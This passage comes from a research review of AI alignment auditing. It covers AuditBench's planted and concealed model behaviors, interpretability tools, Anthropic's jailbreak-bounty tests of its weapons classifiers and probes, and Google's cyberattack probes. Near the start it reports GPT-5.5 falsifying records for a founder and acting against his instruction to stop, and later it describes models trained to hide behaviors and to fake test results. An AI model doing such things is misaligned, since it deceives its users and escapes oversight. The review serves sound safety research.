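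The table can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers developed the fraud scenario largely on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 and chose the transcripts for the labeling test because these involved values that Claude models tend to defend. With only 20 runs, a model that never altered the records could still do so up to about 16% of the time. The results also can't show how much the earlier safety training helped in the new situations, because there are no versions of these models without that training.

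The labeling failure is also a risk for the repair loop, because developers increasingly use models as judges. The automated-researcher study used Sonnet 4.6 as both Petri's auditor and its judge. Nothing suggests that it gave false scores there, and the conditions that produced wrong labels were quite specific. But if a judge favored one kind of behavior, selecting training methods by its scores would pass that preference on to the next model.

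In the fraud scenario, GPT-5.5 helped the founder by altering the records in 13 of 20 runs, but in another run it acted without authorization, warning investors from his own laptop after he had told it to stop. Training against only one of these failures might make the other more common, so developers need to test for both.

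## What interpretability tools add to an alignment audit

Developers can train only against failures they have found. An alignment audit is a search for hidden or unintended tendencies in a model. Researchers measure how much a tool helps in an audit by planting a secret in a model and not telling the investigators what it is.

### A game with four teams

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues described a contest to find a model's hidden objective in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The objective was to please reward models, the systems that stand in for human raters during post-training, and the researchers had trained the model to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three of them found it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues.

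Sparse autoencoders were one of several techniques used in the game. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting which features were active. This can work because a planted objective often leaves traces in unrelated contexts. If features about reward models are active while a model answers a question about gardening, an investigator has a lead without having to guess what to ask. Access to the training data can be more direct, since a search might find the planted material itself. But finding the objective that way is not evidence that reading activations works.

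Four teams are too few to separate the contribution of one technique from the skill of the people using it. People also can't repeat the audit once they know the planted objective. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) made the test repeatable by having AI agents audit the same model. Success may still depend on what is peculiar to that one objective, so a fair test of the tools needs many different objectives.

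### The design of AuditBench

AuditBench, which Sheshadri and colleagues released in February 2026, contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted, hidden behaviors. All are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Some behaviors, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in particular situations. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, another subtly favors Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and a third fakes solutions to impossible coding problems by writing in the expected test results.

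The team planted each behavior in two ways. It trained some models on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant showed the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. It trained the others on 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional evaluations that had caught PRISM-4 behaving this way.

Many of the resulting models confessed when asked, which would have made the audits too easy. The team therefore instructed another language model to act as PRISM-4 with the hidden behavior and attacked it to extract confessions. A language model rewrote these confessions to conceal the behavior, and the team trained the models with planted behavior on the rewritten answers. This taught the models to hide the behavior, using a loop of red-teaming and retraining similar to the one developers use to repair failures.

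Each model received one of two kinds of adversarial training. Supervised fine-tuning, the weaker kind, trained a model only to imitate the rewritten answers. KTO, the stronger kind, also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, and models trained with it confessed less often. The 14 behaviors, two ways of planting them and two kinds of adversarial training give 56 models.

The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten possible behaviors, and the run counted as a success if any of the ten was correct. The team ran it 16 times on each model in each condition, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

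Black-box tools work only with a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box tools read or change its internals. Three of the black-box tools change how the investigator gets text out of the model:

- Prefilling lets the investigator write the beginning of the model's answer, which the model then has to continue.
- User sampling has the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's.
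- Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, without any chat format.

Each also had a scaffolded version, in which a second model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and the investigator received all the results. Another black-box tool provided summaries of earlier Petri audits.

There were five white-box tools. One listed the active sparse autoencoder features. Another, the logit lens, converts activations partway through the network into the words they would produce if the network stopped there. A third, an activation oracle, was a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The last two steered the model, one toward honesty and the other toward the state it is in when its answer has been prefilled with the start of a confession.

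### Success by tool

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behavior |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| User sampling, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, not scaffolded | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools needed no access to the model's internals. Their advantage came from the scaffolding, since the same techniques added nothing when the investigator had to write its own prompts. The most successful tool, scaffolded text completion, found the behavior in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents, which implies an average of only about 31% on the models trained on demonstrations. A model that learned the behavior from documents may reproduce similar documents when given raw text to continue.

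The activation oracle and steering toward confession did best among the white-box tools, each beating ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviors. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

The average effect of the five white-box tools depended on how the team had trained the model:

| How the team planted the behavior | Change in success, weaker adversarial training | Change in success, stronger adversarial training |
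|---|---|---|
| Documents | +6.7 points (from 40.2% to 46.9%) | −3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | Less than 1 point | −3.8 points |

The four groups are the same size, so these changes almost exactly cancel across all 56 models. That average slightly understates how much the other tools helped, because it includes steering toward honesty, which lost 13 points. The other four tools gained about 3 points on average. In its summary of the benchmark, Anthropic says that white-box tools help "primarily on easier targets."

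One of those easier targets was a document-trained model that expresses skepticism about laws regulating AI. With chat alone, the investigator identified the behavior in 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, whose features about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle, and in 15 each with scaffolded prefilling and text completion. An investigator who already had one of the scaffolded tools could have gained almost nothing from the autoencoder on this model. The team had used this model, along with 11 others, to tune its tools, so the result may somewhat overstate how much the autoencoder helps.

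AuditBench added each tool to chat separately, so it does not measure what interpretability would add for an investigator who already has the best black-box tool. Different tools helped the investigator find different behaviors. With the Petri summaries, it more often identified a model that defers to users (41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone), but less often identified a model with strong views on animal welfare (37 runs, compared with 60). Tools that do poorly on average might therefore still be useful in combination.

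### How adversarial training changed the audit

In the document-trained models, the effect of the white-box interpretability tools depended strongly on the adversarial training. The tools improved results by 6.7 points after the weaker training and worsened them by 3.5 points after the stronger training, a difference of about 10 points. Each group has only 14 models, so the small losses could be due to chance, but chance is less likely to explain the disappearance of the gain.

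This is surprising because the adversarial training targeted what the models said, not their activations. A likely explanation is that the investigator has to talk to the model to make use of what it reads from the activations. An activation oracle's answer is only a lead, and a model that has learned to avoid certain admissions is less likely to confirm it. Steering toward confession depends even more directly on the tendency to confess, which the stronger training suppressed. The difference might also partly reflect how the tools were tuned, since all 12 models used for tuning had the weaker training. But tuning can't be the whole explanation, because half of those 12 models had learned from demonstrations, and the tools barely helped with models trained that way.

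Black-box tools also became less effective, mainly on models trained on demonstrations. Those models were the hardest in the benchmark when given the stronger adversarial training, and the investigator succeeded in 22.2% of runs on average. Nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. On document-trained models, the stronger training reduced the success rate of scaffolded text completion by only 4 points.

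Developers rarely deliberately train a model to conceal something, but they do train on red-team findings. If that training removes the visible signs of a problem but not the problem itself, a later audit may have less evidence. AuditBench gives some idea of the size of this effect, but it only compares two kinds of concealment training. Every model in the benchmark had one of them, so the effect compared with no concealment training is unknown.

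The first models with the stronger training also continued past the end of an answer and invented the user's reply, because an error in the data had taught them to. The team corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. All the figures above come from the corrected models.

### The tool-to-agent gap

The team also tested each tool without the investigator. They ran each tool on a fixed set of prompts, then asked a language model that knew the hidden behavior whether the output contained evidence of that behavior. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the investigator's success. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and describe three reasons for it.

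The investigator underuses good tools. In two thirds of the runs where it had plain text completion, it never tried it. With this plain version, it succeeded in only about 15% of runs on document-trained models whose behavior the scaffolded version reliably revealed. It also wasted prefilling by starting the model's answers with words the model would probably have used anyway.

Another reason is that the tools distracted the investigator. When it read the Petri summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as in runs with chat alone. In half of the runs with summaries, it used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behavior. Steering toward honesty was worse because the steered models often admitted to misalignment they did not have. The investigator noticed that the steered and unsteered answers differed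 and followed the false lead.

The investigator may also have good evidence and fail to draw the right conclusion. For the model that fakes solutions to coding problems, the autoencoder's output included a feature about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and code and never checked whether the model was hard-coding test results. A judge who knows the behavior can easily see that this feature fits it, but an investigator has to identify the behavior from an enormous number of possibilities.

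This last problem makes demonstrations of interpretability tools hard to judge. A researcher who already knows a model's secret can nearly always find a feature that matches it. The gap may shrink as investigators improve, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model by current standards. But a stronger investigator would probably also learn more from chat alone, so the tools' contribution might not grow.

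### The same behavior, planted differently

The document-trained and demonstration-trained models in AuditBench may differ because one method of planting the behavior leaves clearer traces inside the network, or because it produces stronger behavior, which is easier to notice by any method. AuditBench did not hold the strength of the behavior constant.

Szablewski and colleagues planted three harmless quirks in two small open models, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, which have about a billion parameters each. The quirks were false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines when the subject is military. They planted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training until the versions showed it about equally often, in most cases within 6 percentage points.

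Six of the seven methods added a separate round of training at the end, on demonstrations, documents or pairs of better and worse answers, alone or mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data. For the seventh, the researchers put the quirk into the preference data that OLMo's developers had used and repeated that stage of training. According to their blog summary, also called *The Model Organism Lottery*, the altered examples made up less than 2.5% of the data. The seventh method is closer to how a model might pick up a fault in practice, as OLMo 2 did when GPT-4o graded some harmful answers above refusals.

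The researchers then tried to find the quirks with an activation oracle, steering, the logit lens and a variant of it. They also tried sparse autoencoders but left them out of the main results because they found too little usable signal. In the main tests, each tool used the difference between the altered model's activations and the original model's. The prompts for the activation oracle were unrelated to the quirk.

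How easy a quirk was to detect depended heavily on how the researchers had planted it, even when the model displayed it just as often. Versions with the quirk in the original preference data were usually among the hardest. The activation oracle led to a correct identification in about 11% of attempts on them, compared with an average of 41% for all trained models. Otherwise, the ranking of the training methods changed from one quirk to another and sometimes between OLMo and Gemma. AuditBench's finding that quirks trained through documents are easier to detect than those trained through demonstrations may therefore not hold generally.

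The researchers produced another 96 models by training unaltered models on answers written by a model from the other family, which already had the quirk. These students showed the quirk about as often as their teachers, but the activation oracle succeeded in only 16% of attempts on them. The researchers suggest that the original training texts were stylistically odd and that this oddness left much of the trace the oracle detects. The students never saw those texts and learned the quirk from ordinary-looking answers.

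Diluting the training with unrelated text, which other researchers had hoped would make planted behavior more realistic, had no consistent effect. Across eight comparisons on OLMo, dilution substantially lowered the activation oracle's accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

Retraining the cake-baking models with the data in a different order gave similar results, so chance in training probably doesn't explain the large differences. This is a weak check, however, because the tools did poorly on that quirk and their scores had little room to vary.

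The tools generally worked better when they could compare the altered model with its original. An auditor of a commercial model often has no such original, because no version of the model is known to lack the fault. The models in these experiments were tiny and the quirks trivial, so the percentages don't carry over to a large model with a dangerous goal. Szablewski and colleagues expect quirks acquired earlier in training to be even harder to find, but they did not test this.

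### Behavior that nobody planted

*Would This Change Your Answer?*, by Karvonen and colleagues, studied behavior that models had acquired in their normal training rather than behavior researchers had planted. Three activation-reading tools failed to help in that study. Because nobody knows the true cause of such behavior, the team used a method called CHIVE, which tests possible causes by editing the prompt and measuring what changes.

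In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing a function with two inputs named "max" and "min". The function picks a random whole number from zero up to but not including max, then adds min. With inputs of 10 and 2 it can return anything from 2 to 11, but Gemma wrote that it returns 2 to 9. Gemma made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 when the inputs were named "a" and "b", so the names evidently caused the mistakes.

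Claude Opus 4.6 produced well over a thousand such investigations for each main target model. It read 30 answers to each prompt, picked out unexpected behavior, and tried about 10 to 15 edits per case. Most of the prompts came from real chatbot conversations. The team turned the results into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behavior occurs. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it changed the rate by no more than 15. The false claims were plausible because they involved edits that Opus had chosen to test.

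A second model, the predictor, read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some conditions it could also query one tool up to five times. The tools were an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder, and a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words. The table shows the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each score is the chance that the predictor rated a random true claim more probable than a random false one, so guessing would give 0.5.

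| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two made Gemini clearly worse. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B and a reasoning model. Changing the number of queries allowed made no difference, nor did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimizing the instructions for each tool. Karvonen had led the development of activation oracles, and others on the team had worked on the natural-language autoencoder, so they had no obvious reason to want this outcome.

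### Why the tools rarely revealed causes

The tools did affect the predictor's verdicts. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus changed its verdict on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually to predict that the edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the two changes roughly cancel out.

The tools' output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit changed and the behavior in question, but almost never connected them. A judge model found a statement of the form "X causes Y" in the natural-language autoencoder's output for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). Reading the output for every token of the conversation, instead of just the tokens the predictor had selected, raised this to only 1.2%.

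Vaguer hints were more common, appearing for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. But the predictor could already get nearly all of the information in them from the conversation, so adding them to its estimates improved the score by 0.001.

Two cases from earlier runs show how the same tool could help or mislead. In one, Gemma wrongly explained a piece of code as a trick to prevent compiler optimization, and the predictor had to estimate the probability that it would still do so if the surrounding code were removed. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned compiler optimization but never the surrounding code. This suggested a memorized association, and the predictor correctly raised its estimate from 0.25 to 0.72. In the other, Gemma filled in "xqc", the name of a famous Twitch streamer, when the user had named no channel. The descriptions mentioned famous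 streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had come up with the name itself. In fact, Gemma had copied it from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt, as the predictor had suspected before using the tool.

An activation records what the network computes in a single run, but a causal claim is about what would happen in a different run. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that activations alone may not be enough to test such claims, and that researchers might have to trace how the network's weights turn one activation into the next. Alternatively, the activations might contain the information in a form that current tools don't reveal.

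Planted behavior is easier to find because an investigator can look for something out of place. If a model has learned to keep a secret word, a good strategy is to read which concepts are active just before it answers and note any that are absent from the conversation. The cause of the random-number function's behavior was a pair of visible names, and nothing in the activations would have stood out as foreign.

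### What CHIVE leaves untested

CHIVE tests prediction, but supporters of interpretability often recommend the tools for discovering possible explanations, which people can then check by other means. On this view, a tool could be valuable even if it can't show which explanation is right.

Karvonen and colleagues examined this argument using four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested why a model behaved oddly. They described each behavior to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, both trained before the cases appeared, and asked for the five most likely causes. For every behavior, the published explanation was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. In one case, a model had answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated answers, and Opus 4.1 suggested this cause every time.

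This weakens the argument for discovery, but there were only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers. The test also began with a behavior someone had already noticed. In audits like those in AuditBench, the investigator has to find the behavior first, and some white-box tools in AuditBench helped with the easier models. Karvonen and colleagues accept that tools may be useful for finding behaviors and for scanning many conversations for anything unusual.

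It is also hard for a tool to add anything when the predictor can see the whole conversation. CHIVE includes only behaviors with a concrete cause that an edit to the prompt could change, so the cause is often visible in the text. Developers use activation-reading tools on released models for questions the text may not answer, such as whether a model suspected a test without saying so. CHIVE can't include such questions because nobody can reliably check the answers. The tools' failure on the easier, checkable questions is still a bad sign, but it is indirect evidence about the harder ones.

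Finally, CHIVE allowed the predictor to read activations but not to change them. This restriction makes sense for the test, because suppressing the activations associated with the names "max" and "min" and seeing the mistake disappear is nearly the same as running the experiment whose result the predictor is supposed to guess. But it also excludes steering and related methods, which can provide direct evidence about causes. The evidence on whether steering helps investigators is mixed. In AuditBench, steering toward confession was one of the best white-box tools, while steering toward honesty was the worst tool of all.

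## Activation probes and classifiers tested by human red-teamers

Screening conversations for help with weapons using an activation probe is easier than auditing a model's activations to find out what is wrong with it, because the probe's builders know what they are looking for and can label examples of it. Anthropic built such a probe into a safeguard for Claude. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how the probe performed alongside a trained classifier when red-teamers tried to bypass both for money.

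The safeguard is meant to stop people from getting information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It addresses misuse, and the results don't show whether Claude is deceptive. The whole team works at Anthropic, so the developer was testing its own product, although most of the attackers came from outside the company.

### The first generation

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) introduced the approach in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, had a language model generate examples of both, and fine-tuned other language models as classifiers to tell them apart. One classifier checked the user's prompt, and another scored Claude's answer as it appeared so that the system could cut it off partway.

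Anthropic then invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all of a set of forbidden questions. It chose this target because a non-expert trying to make a weapon would need reliable help at many steps. About 183 people actively took part, for up to $15,000 per report. In an estimated 4,720 hours, nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gave. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A later version, built to block chemical weapons content, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to less than 5%.

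The team also replayed a sample of the red-teamers' prompts with different protections switched on:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Safety training | About 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

With the defences applied in this order, safety training lowered the attack success rate by 2 percentage points, the input classifier by 12 and the output classifier by 1.5. Although the output classifier contributed the least, it stopped three quarters of the attacks that reached it.

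The comparison also understates the effect of safety training. The red-teamers wrote these prompts to get past the classifiers, often by changing a question until it was nearly harmless. Sharma and colleagues think this is why even the unprotected model produced a harmful answer only 16% of the time.

### Four designs

Further testing of the first-generation classifiers found answers that looked harmless unless read together with the question. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer in the context of the whole conversation. This used about 50% more compute because a larger model now checked the output.

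To save money, they next built a cascade. A small classifier screens everything and passes suspicious conversations to a larger one, which makes the decision. If the small classifier costs *c*₁ per conversation, the large one costs *c*₂, and a share *p* of traffic reaches the large one, the average cost is

*c*₁ + *p* × *c*₂.

The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed about 10% of traffic on to it, so the cascade used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of running the large classifier on all traffic. The team also switched to a newer large classifier, which by itself reduced compute threefold.

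In the final design, a linear probe on Claude's own activations replaces the small classifier. Claude computes those activations anyway, so *c*₁ is close to zero. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, which brings the cost down to roughly 0.055 × *c*₂, an eighth of the previous figure. For the conversations it passes on, the system combines both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

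The table compares the four designs. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The compute figures cover only the safeguard and are scaled so that the first generation equals 100.

| Design | Model guarded | Cost | Refusals in real traffic | Serious vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries |
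|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 |

Cunningham and colleagues compare their final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. The improvement is much smaller against their own version of the first generation, which had a refusal rate of 0.073%. The final system also refused slightly more than the cascade. The 0.05% comes from a month in which the final system ran on real traffic without blocking anything, while the other rates come from the first week after each system went live.

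This table has no separate row for red-teaming. Red-teaming exposed the weakness that led to the exchange classifier, supplied attacks for setting the cascade's first threshold, and then measured the results. Nobody built a version of the system without those findings, so the experiment can't show how much red-teaming contributed.

### How the probe scores text

The probe computes a new weighted sum of activations for every token:

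*s*ₜ = *w* · *h*ₜ + *b*,

where *h*ₜ contains the activations from all of the model's network layers at token *t*. A single odd word can produce a high score, so during training the team averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, which requires storing only one number.

Training such a probe is awkward because each label covers a whole conversation. A harmful conversation may begin with several harmless paragraphs, and a probe that learned to flag those paragraphs would also flag many innocent users. The team therefore weighted the training error at each position by

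*w*ₜ = exp(*s̄*ₜ) / Σ exp(*s̄*),

where *s̄*ₜ is the averaged score at that position and the sum runs over all positions. If three positions score −4, 0 and 3, their weights are about 0.1%, 5% and 95%. In a harmful conversation, the probe is therefore free to give the innocent opening a low score. In a harmless one, the most suspicious passage has the largest weight, so training strongly discourages false alarms.

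Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

### Different detectors, different misses

The team compared designs on about 7,000 exchanges written by red-teamers whose attacks had never been used for training. They set every detector to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The best probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks, fewer than the small classifier in the cascade and almost as few as the large one. But it raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions. Averaging the scores and weighting the errors each helped, and the two together worked best. Reading fewer network layers made the probe worse.

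Averaging the probe's score with the large classifier's stopped more attacks than either did alone. It also stopped more than averaging the large and small classifiers' scores, although the probe takes far less compute to run than the small classifier. This is probably because the probe's ranking of the attacks differed more from the large classifier's than the small classifier's ranking did. The team had trained all three on similar data, so the difference probably arises because the probe reads Claude's activations instead of processing the text with a separate model.

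This is good evidence that an interpretability tool can add something to a trained classifier, but it probably overstates the benefit. The team chose the weights for each pair on the same attacks it used for the comparison, although equal weights did nearly as well. The attacks were also fixed. If the red-teamers had developed them against separate classifiers, they would exploit those classifiers' weaknesses, and almost any other kind of detector would look useful.

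The final system also can't take full advantage of the difference, because the large classifier only examines conversations whose probe score reaches the threshold. The classifier can correct the probe's false alarms and help with borderline cases, but it can't catch an attack that the probe scores as clearly harmless.

### What the small counts can show

The vulnerability rate fell from 0.0187 to 0.0051 per thousand queries, but the last figure rests on a single discovery. If vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is λ, the probability of finding at most one is

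e^(−λ) × (1 + λ).

This falls to 2.5% at λ = 5.57, so one discovery is compatible with an expected number as high as 5.57, or 0.028 per thousand queries. The same calculation gives these 95% intervals:

| Design | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 0.0187 | 0.0100 to 0.0320 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.0089 | 0.0011 to 0.0320 |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.0088 | 0.0029 to 0.0205 |
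| Probe and classifier | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.0281 |

All four intervals overlap heavily. They are probably also too narrow, because each person submits a long run of queries and one skilled participant can make several discoveries.

Anthropic also changed the rules halfway through, before testing the cascade. It replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria. It also paid more for attacks that worked on every question and less for partial successes. Better information and higher rewards should have made attackers more effective, but lower pay for partial success may have discouraged some of the attacks that count as serious vulnerabilities. The new questions could also have affected the results, because questions varied in difficulty. In the first bounty program, only four reports succeeded on the hardest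 question, while more than 30 succeeded on the easiest.

The fairest comparisons are therefore between designs tested under the same rules. If the exchange classifier were no better than the separate classifiers, a result at least this favorable to it would occur about 25% of the time. The corresponding figure for the final system compared with the cascade is about 51%. Together, the three designs that read the whole exchange had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, a result that would occur only about 4.5% of the time if they were no better than the separate classifiers. This is some evidence that reading the question and answer together helped, although the pooled comparison mixes different rules and models.

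Human red-teaming provides no comparable evidence that the probe made Claude harder to attack. The rounds do support the narrower claim that replacing the small classifier with a probe cut the safeguard's compute to about an eighth without a detectable loss of protection. A moderate loss could have gone undetected, because the final interval extends to about three times the cascade's measured rate.

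### How hard the attackers had to work

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, and most of them failed. The one person who found a serious vulnerability reported spending 30 hours on it, which is closer than the combined total to what a talented attacker would need.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that the quickest discovery of a vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours, the longest of the four designs. But the quickest of thirteen discoveries will usually be faster than a single discovery, even if the systems are equally hard to break. The cascade's five vulnerabilities took an average of 33 hours to find, so these times don't show that the final system took longer to break.

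Attacks that get past the classifiers can also make the model's answers worse. Two of the attacks on the first generation of classifiers lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science exam from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%, so an attacker using them would have had access to a much less capable model. The large difference between the two results suggests that a better attack might reduce performance less.

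The number of universal jailbreaks found depends on the testers and the standard they are held to. Sharma and colleagues reported none for their prototype. An apparent one relied on a software fault that let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, a summary of the later work, mentions one universal jailbreak against the first generation. Cunningham and colleagues counted four against their version of it, using half the detail of an unguarded model's answers as the standard. These figures probably come from different rounds and versions, and the prototype was much stricter than anything Anthropic could offer customers.

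Bounty participants found no attack on the cascade that got answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unguarded model's. The abstract of the conference version of *Constitutional Classifiers++* cites this result and presents the cascade as the production-grade system. But according to a footnote in the longer version, expert red-teamers outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks against the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. More than half a million queries from bounty participants had therefore not shown what more capable attackers could do. Cunningham and colleagues report no comparable expert test of the final system, so the evidence that it resists universal jailbreaks comes only from the bounty program.

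They also did not test whether filtering the same knowledge out of Claude's training data would leave a successful attacker with less to extract.

### Google's probes

Google DeepMind's experience suggests that the details of a probe matter a great deal. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to filter because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers.

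The table compares a simple linear probe, which averages its scores over the whole prompt, with the probe the team selected for further tests. The selected probe computes weighted averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest. The last column shows Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to act as a classifier.

| Test | Simple probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
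| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several messages missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Published jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests disguised by another model missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Ordinary short requests flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

The simple probe missed almost every attack in the very long prompts, probably because averaging over hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens drowned out one harmful request. Averaging over short stretches of the prompt instead, and taking the highest result, solved this without training on long prompts. Another kind of probe did well after training on long prompts, but that training cost 22 times as much.

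As in Anthropic's tests, the probe and Gemini had different weaknesses. The probe was better at recognizing published jailbreaks, while Gemini was better at recognizing disguised requests and attacks spread over several messages. When the team sent Gemini the 8% of prompts the probe was least certain about, the combination had a lower overall error than either alone. However, the margins of error are wide, and many overlap.

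Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defense. Alotaibi and Ahmed found the same weakness in their probe. A probe's score on a fixed set of attacks is therefore a poor substitute for the kind of human testing Anthropic paid for.

### Larger models and more labels

Developers have to train a new probe for every new model. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, October 2026) examines whether a probe's accuracy can be predicted. Wei, of Anthropic, was also a lead researcher on *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

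They trained probes of the same design as Anthropic's on 20 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using between 32 and a million labeled examples. They measured the probability that a probe gives a random harmless example a higher score than a random harmful one, so guessing gives an error of 0.5. With plenty of labels, the error falls steadily with model size:

*E*(*N*) = *A* × *N*^(−α),

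where *N* is the number of parameters in billions. For jailbreaks on the Qwen2.5 models, *A* is 0.172 and α is 0.207. Each doubling of the model's size therefore reduces the error by about 13%, from roughly 0.20 for the smallest model to 0.07 for the largest.

With *D* labels, the expected error is

*E*(*N*, *D*) = *E*(*N*) + [0.5 − *E*(*N*)] × *B* / (*B* + *D*√*N*).

The constant *B* is about 2,100 for jailbreaks. With 1,000 labels, the formula gives an error of about 0.28 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.16 for the 72-billion-parameter one. Probes on larger models can thus reach a lower error, and they need fewer labels to do so. Wu and Wei fitted the formulas to smaller models and predicted the next larger model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases.

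Jailbreaks remained difficult even for the largest model's probe. It needed about 120 labels to reach an error of 0.10 on plain harmful requests, and 20,000 to reach the same error on similar requests inside known jailbreaks. No model's probe reached 0.05 on jailbreaks, even with a million labels.

These figures can't be converted into vulnerability rates. Wu and Wei used a fixed collection of public jailbreaks, with no attackers adapting to the probe. Their main results come from base models, whereas Anthropic's probe runs on a post-trained assistant. In a check on one task, a simpler probe did better on the post-trained Qwen2.5 models than on their base versions, which is encouraging. An average error of 0.07 may still mean many missed attacks when a probe is allowed to flag only one harmless conversation in a thousand.

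The dependence on model size also makes Anthropic's four designs harder to compare. Cunningham and colleagues argue that switching from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 mattered little because robustness depends mainly on the classifier. That is plausible when the classifier is a separate model, but the final system's probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model it guards, so the same design could perform better or worse on another Claude model.

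## Pre-release assessments of frontier models

Before releasing a model, a developer has to combine results from all these layers into one judgment about whether the model is safe enough. System cards and risk reports contain the public part of that judgment. They describe many tests but seldom compare a model with and without a single layer. One exception is Anthropic's comparison of Opus 5 with and without prompt-injection probes.

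### From test results to a risk level

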